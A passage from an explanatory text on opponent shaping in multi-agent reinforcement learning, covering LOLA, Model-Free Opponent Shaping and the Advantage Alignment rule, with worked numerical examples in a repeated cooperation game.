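
V₂ = 1 − y + γxy(4 − y)

At γ = 0.9 and x = y = 1/2, player 1's ordinary gradient is −0.675, so an ordinary learner would lower x and reward cooperation less often. The added term is η × 2.7 × 3.1 = 8.37η. If η is above about 0.081, player 1 raises x instead, because rewarding cooperation makes player 2 cooperate more.

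*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) recounts that when both players used LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat. But LOLA looks only one update ahead and must assume a particular learning rule for the other player. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, a 2022 method by Chris Lu and colleagues, treats the other player's whole learning process as a game in its own right and learns by trial and error how to influence it in the long run.

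Looking further ahead does not always make the outcome fairer. In the example above, if player 1 fixes x at 1, player 2 learns to always cooperate, and player 1 averages 3.2 while player 2 averages 2.7. If player 1 fixes x at 5/9, player 2 still does best by always cooperating, but player 1 averages 4 and player 2 averages 1.5. These are the same averages as in the one-sided arrangement at the start of the folk theorem discussion.

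A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, published by Duque and colleagues in 2025, avoids LOLA's second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its rule, which replaces player i's advantage at step t with

Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [Σₖ γ^(t−k) Aᵢ(k)] Aⱼ(t)

The outer sum is over the other players, the inner sum is over the earlier steps k, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Because the rule changes only the advantages, it can be used in PPO and works with neural networks, hidden information and more than two players.

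Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9 and there has been one earlier step, in which player 1's advantage was 2. Player 1 now considers an action whose advantage is −1 for itself and 1 for player 2. The modified advantage is −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 1 = 0.62, so player 1 becomes more likely to take the action. If the earlier advantage had been −2, the modified advantage would be −2.62 and player 1 would become less likely to take it. Like tit-for-tat, the rule makes a player's willingness to help the other depend on how it has fared so far.
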